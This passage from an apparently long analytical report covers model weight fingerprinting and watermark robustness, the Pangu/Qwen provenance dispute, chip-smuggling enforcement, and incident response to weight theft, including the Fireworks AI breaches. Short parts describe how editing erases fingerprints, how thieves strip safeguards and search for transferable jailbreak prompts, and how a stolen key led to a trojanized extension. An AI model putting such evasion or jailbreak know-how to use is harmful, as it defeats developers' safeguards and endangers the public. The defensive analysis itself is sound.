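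An inherited watermark indicates that a model learned from marked text, but not how its developer got that text. An honest developer may have collected it online, where customers publish AI answers. This kind of watermark also does not help against someone who steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the program that adds the watermark.

### What survives editing

Further training hardly affects the best weight comparisons, but it can weaken simpler ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that cosine similarity fell clearly for some fine-tuned models. Planted replies are more fragile. Most models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) kept theirs after further training, but *EverTracer* (2025) lists cases in which other schemes' success rates fell to 0%. These tests also use little further training. The largest training set in *CTCC* (2025),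 another study of planted fingerprints, has 52,000 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that would be less than a ten-thousandth of the further training Llemma went through.

Evidence on how well watermarks survive is mixed. The watermark in *Radioactive Feedback* was weaker but still detectable after more training, and targeted removal weakened it further. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an inherited watermark was not very robust.

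Compression does less damage. The 0.998 score above came from a model compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, and the planted replies in *Prompt2Fingerprint* also survived compression.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, usually by averaging. *EverTracer* reports that merging can erase planted replies. The merged weights still contain a trace of each parent model, and for one public merge Bin Adil and Aamir recovered each parent's share to within 0.011 of the published recipe.

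Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Meta built Llama 3.2-3B from layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues could still work out which ones. Methods that examine only a model's answers give more varied results. *CTCC* reports that ProFLingo, which relies on specially crafted questions, coped better with merging and further training than with pruning, even though the tests removed only 10% to 20% of the model. Some tests from 2026 are harsher: *The Shape of Ownership* prunes up to half the weights, and *From Bits to Beliefs* includes merges in which the marked model contributes only a tenth.

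Most of these figures come from each method's inventors. An auditor should ask for an independent test on models edited as heavily as a real copier would edit them.

### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Qwen?

Huawei published its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, alleging that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by converting it into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

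The method measures how widely the weights vary in each layer. It does this for four tables of weights in the model's attention component, producing a curve for each table with one point per layer. It then scores how closely two models' curves match, with 1 as a perfect match. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four tables, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in a known case of upcycling, Alibaba's own Qwen1.5-MoE.

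The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025).

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. That would explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse another's code without using its weights.

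A more serious weakness of the statistical evidence is that nobody knows how often unrelated models would score 0.927. The main comparison covered 12 models, or 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. As with the chip inspections, showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% would take about 300 unrelated pairs, none scoring 0.927 or higher. Each curve also has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so two smooth curves can match closely by chance.

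*Who Built This Model?* (2026) supports this criticism. It compares four methods, including one it calls PDF, which is probably HonestAGI's "parameter distribution fingerprinting". PDF gave high scores to unrelated models as well as related ones, while two of the other methods gave unrelated models scores near zero.

HonestAGI answered that one or two overlaps might be coincidence but that Pangu had too many, in several parts of the model, according to an unofficial copy of HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint*. This argument is reasonable only if the overlaps are independent, and similar training methods could produce several at once. The paper is also careless in places, crediting ProFLingo to the wrong researchers and giving Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one section and 15 trillion in another. These mistakes don't change the correlations, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat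 the work.

The evidence was strong enough to justify an investigation but not to establish that Pangu came from Qwen. Both companies published their weights, so outsiders can apply better tests, including *AWM*, which is designed to account for upcycling. Huawei could also release early checkpoints and training logs. The earliest checkpoints should produce near-gibberish if Pangu was trained from scratch, but would already be fluent if it was built from Qwen.

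### From common origin to unauthorised copying

Similar weights can show that two models have a common origin, but whether anyone broke the law depends on who copied what, and on what terms. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, therefore goes too far in stating that high similarity "often indicates copyright infringement".

In the Pangu case, even proof of common origin would not have shown theft. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices. If Huawei used Qwen2.5-14B, the complaint would be that Huawei left out the notices and made false claims about Pangu's origin.

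The tests by Zhu and colleagues also can't show which of two related models came from the other, or whether both came from a third. They confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, shares its origin with Meta's Llama 2. Any other model built on Llama 2 would therefore match Miqu too, even if nobody had copied Mistral's work. To rule this out, an investigator can subtract the shared ancestor's weights from both models and compare the remaining differences. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the changes made by separate training runs are nearly unrelated, unless the runs used overlapping data.

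A claimant would need dated checkpoints and training records to show that its model came first. It would also need evidence that the defendant had access to the weights, such as a download log or a link to an insider, and that no licence or partnership allowed the use. A shared origin is much stronger evidence of theft when the original model is closed, because few people could have held the weights lawfully. The claimant would still have to show that the law protects the weights. A trade-secret claim requires the claimant to have kept them reasonably secure, and the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers numbers produced by a training program.

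The court also has to know that the tested file is the one the defendant used. Investigators should record its hash when they obtain it, so that both sides' experts can confirm they are examining the same file. If investigators have only the model's answers, they can cite a match on secret prompts when asking the court to order disclosure of the weights.

US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. A p-value of one in a billion practically rules out coincidence, but it is not the probability that the defendant is innocent, because the defendant may have had a licence or the claimant may have been the one who copied.

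## What can be done once a leak is confirmed

After a leak, a chip seller or model developer can usually stop further leaks but seldom recovers the chips or weights that have already gone. The first hours matter most, because shipments are still moving and stolen passwords still work.

### Stopping and tracing chips

The seller first holds every pending order from the buyer, including orders placed by sister companies or through distributors. The hold has to be this wide because a buyer can get equipment indirectly. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed, for example, but much of Megaspeed's equipment had come from server makers. BIS can bind all suppliers at once with a temporary denial order, which bars a company from receiving American goods for up to 180 days and can be renewed.

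A sudden hold also warns the smuggler, so the seller should speak to BIS before explaining the delay to the buyer. Agents may want to watch the goods first, as they did at the New Jersey warehouse.

The next step is to search past sales for the same people, addresses, bank accounts and freight forwarders. A shared forwarder is weak evidence because forwarders have many honest customers, but a shared payer is much stronger evidence. The search produces a list of serial numbers that customs officers and other manufacturers can look for. It can also reveal a repeat offender's earlier leaks.

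Investigators can usually seize only what has not yet reached China. Taiwan stopped 56 of the 130 servers in the Flying Tiger case, and American authorities seized the goods in Atlanta and New Jersey before they left the country. A buyer in China generally breaks no Chinese law by owning the chips, so the Chinese police have no reason to seize them. The United States also has no extradition treaty with China. Even if a court eventually recovered an H100 that arrived in late 2024, its owner would already have had two years' use of it.

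Once a leak is confirmed, the government can prosecute those responsible, and the manufacturer can refuse to repair the chips or support their software. US export rules forbid anyone from servicing an item they know was illegally exported. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one could repair up to 500 a month. Much of the software is also free to download. Refusing support is probably most effective against users of the newest large systems, which independent repairers know less well.

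### Whether penalties deter

A criminal violation of US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

The largest fines have gone to established companies for selling products other than AI chips. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over hard drives sold to Huawei, and Cadence agreed in 2025 to pay about $140 million over chip-design tools sold to a Chinese military university. A large fine would have had little effect on Hao Global, which, unlike these companies, had almost no assets to lose.

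Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million worth of chips and resells them for $20 million, the top of Epoch AI's price range. The maximum civil fine is $20 million. If the smuggler has a 25% chance of having to pay it, the expected fine is $5 million, half the $10 million profit before expenses. The fine alone would cancel the profit only if that chance reached 50%. Prison adds to the deterrent, but only for people the police can reach. Steven Chang and the head of Flying Tiger are still at large.

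The evidence on deterrence is thin and not very encouraging. Hsu's company apparently kept buying chips for some months after agents stopped its shipment in February 2025. The busiest weeks in the Super Micro case came after Singapore arrested three men over diverted servers. Most of the smuggling that researchers have estimated took place before the first American conviction, in late 2025, so those estimates can't show whether convictions deter smuggling. A rise in Chinese resale prices after the 2026 prosecutions would be some evidence of deterrence, although changes in export policy also affect prices.

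### The first steps after a theft of weights

The developer has to shut the intruder out without destroying the evidence. It can block outgoing traffic from the affected machines, copy their logs and memory to a place the intruder can't reach, and only then rebuild them. Switching the machines off before copying their memory would erase it.

The developer then replaces every password and key the intruder could have read. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two companies, followed by the security firm Wiz, whose keys had leaked through AI hosting platforms. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes, with a single request from a home internet address. Heavy use began four days later in one case and seven in the other, and together cost more than $100,000 at list prices. Replacing the keys on the first day would have prevented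 nearly all of that cost. A leaked key works until the service that issued it cancels it, so deleting the stored copy is not enough.

To find out what was copied, the developer compares the read log with the record of outgoing traffic. If an intruder opened a two-terabyte weights file but only 50 gigabytes left the network, the intruder probably didn't get the whole model, because even the extreme compression described earlier would leave a file of about 140 gigabytes. If the logs have gaps, it is safest to assume the intruder took everything the stolen credentials gave access to.

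Customers need to hear early so they can replace their own keys. Legal duties to tell the authorities vary. California's frontier-AI act requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, while companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to report a serious theft within five days.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers, responded to two breaches in October 2026. It found the first on 6 October, when it noticed someone misusing its internal credentials. Reports of the breach do not say when the intruder first got in.

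The theft continued after the intruder was found. An attacker used the stolen credentials to take Uber drivers' data on 7 October, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published its first security bulletin on 9 October. Uber had set up alerts on the storage it shared with Fireworks, but they did not go off because the credentials were valid and the data moved by a permitted route. An alert for unusual data volumes might have worked better.

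Greig (2026) explains in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second breach began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They reached the machines the next day and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected and stopped this attack the same day. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

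Fireworks first said that the October intruder had read secrets (passwords and keys) used in evaluation jobs, and that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It revised this on 9 November. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the company as reporting "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists billing records, datasets and model weights among the data exposed. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the first breach. Customers who relied on the October bulletin therefore spent a month believing their models had not been touched.

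The customers' own accounts of the hack changed too. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* describes what the software company Notion learned and when. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) gives the share of Notion's workspaces affected. The coding company Cursor at first disclosed only a tampered extension (a small add-on program), as reported in Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). It connected the tampering to Fireworks two weeks later, on 13 November according to the Russian business site Инк.

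| Company | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 October: secrets only; no sign of access to models or datasets | 9 November: billing data, and for some accounts datasets and incomplete models |
| Notion | 2 November: apparently only artificial test data | 8 November: real chat transcripts, from fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| Cursor | 30 October: tampered extension, up to 5,000 users | 13 November: the attack began with a key that Fireworks had exposed |
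| Uber | 7,870 drivers, from notices in three states | 149,346 people notified |

The last figure, from UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, is about 19 times the early count, mainly because the early count covered few states.

A company that replaces only the first stolen key can leave the attacker with other working credentials, so it also has to check what each key could open and replace any credentials stored there. *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, in Network Security Magazine, describes a case where one stolen key led to others. The key opened a store of records from coding sessions, some of which contained passwords. The attacker used the passwords to enter Cursor's internal tools, and later used another stolen credential to plant the extension. The extension was available for about 11 hours and tried to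 give the attacker remote access to users' computers.

Fireworks hired outside investigators and told the police. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), it also replaced credentials, isolated affected systems and preserved its logs. It temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. These steps inconvenienced honest customers, but they closed routes an intruder might still have known about.

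The reports don't identify the affected models or say whether the intruder copied the files or only opened them. "Incomplete" could mean that training was unfinished or that parts of the file were missing. A nearly finished checkpoint may work almost as well as the final model, while a file with missing layers may be useless. It was also unclear whether the same group carried out both breaches. 杨 reports that Fireworks had not ruled out finding more damage.

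The loss of weights may have been fairly small, because Fireworks' customers mostly build on models that anyone can download. A thief gains the customer's own changes to those models. These changes are often stored as an adapter, a file that modifies a public model and is small enough to steal easily. A 200-megabyte adapter would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second cap on outbound data in 27 minutes.

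Court proceedings may reveal more. A former Uber driver filed a proposed class action on 17 November, alleging that Fireworks failed to secure the storage. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) notes that these are only allegations. Uber's notice says that its cloud security team oversaw the storage, so responsibility for protecting it is likely to be disputed.

### Removing public copies

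If stolen weights appear on a public website, the developer can ask the site to remove them, as Meta did after LLaMA leaked in March 2023. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another, and some people also uploaded copies to Hugging Face. On 6 March, three days after the leak, Meta asked Hugging Face to take those copies down, and it did. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the weights, and GitHub removed the program the next day.

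The removal requests made LLaMA harder for casual users to find, but the BitTorrent copies stayed available because no single company hosted them. By 10 March a programmer had released software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Another drawback of asking for removal is that it confirms the file is genuine. When Miqu appeared, Mistral's chief executive instead acknowledged the leak and suggested that the person who had posted the model credit Mistral.

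Takedowns are still worth trying in the first hours, when there may be only a few copies. A hash of the leaked file helps hosting sites block exact copies, and a fingerprint can catch edited ones. None of this helps if the thief keeps the file private, as a state or a competitor probably would.

### Living with a stolen model

Once the developer can't recover the stolen copies, it can try to limit the thief's access to chips. Cloud companies can check who is renting their chips and search their storage for the stolen file. These measures mostly limit the scale of use. At $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server that can hold a compressed trillion-parameter model costs about $17,500 a month, which many criminal groups could afford.

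The developer should also prepare for misuse, starting by testing the stolen version with its safeguards removed, because a thief can remove them. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to find as many as possible and report them to the software's makers before the thief exploits them. If it can help with biological weapons, the developer should warn the companies that make DNA to order so they can screen orders more strictly. The warnings must be specific enough to act on without revealing to other criminals what the model can do.

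Replacing the model on the developer's own service protects its customers, because someone who holds the weights can make unlimited, unobserved attempts to find prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that prompts found this way on open models also worked on some closed ones, so the developer should also retest any other model it built from the same base. Replacing the model makes the stolen copy less attractive to buyers but doesn't otherwise affect it.

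### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model loses commercial value quickly. In July 2023, four months after LLaMA leaked, Meta released a stronger successor, Llama 2, and let most businesses use it for free. In April 2024, about 13 months after the leak, Meta released an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone could lawfully download. It scored 66.6% on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, compared with 63.4% for the largest leaked LLaMA model, which had 65 billion parameters.

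Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Sending a terabyte under a cap of 1 megabit per second takes about as long. If the gap is still that short, a thief held to that speed would finish the transfer about when similar open models came out. The average can mislead, though, because a thief would probably choose a model with some ability that open models lack, or one that the developer had not yet released.

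A stolen model can lose its commercial value without becoming less dangerous. Businesses compare it with its competitors, so it is worth less each time a better model comes out. The harm it can do depends on the defences against it. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do as much harm five years later, unless vaccines, screening or other protections have improved. It will also be cheaper to run, so more people will be able to afford it.

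A leaked model's usefulness for hacking probably declines faster, since software makers fix flaws and defenders get newer models of their own. But many people are slow to install the fixes, as in the LastPass break-in.

The theft matters less once someone publishes an equally dangerous model, because criminals no longer need the stolen one. The danger to the public is still at least as great as before, and the developer still needs its preparations for misuse.
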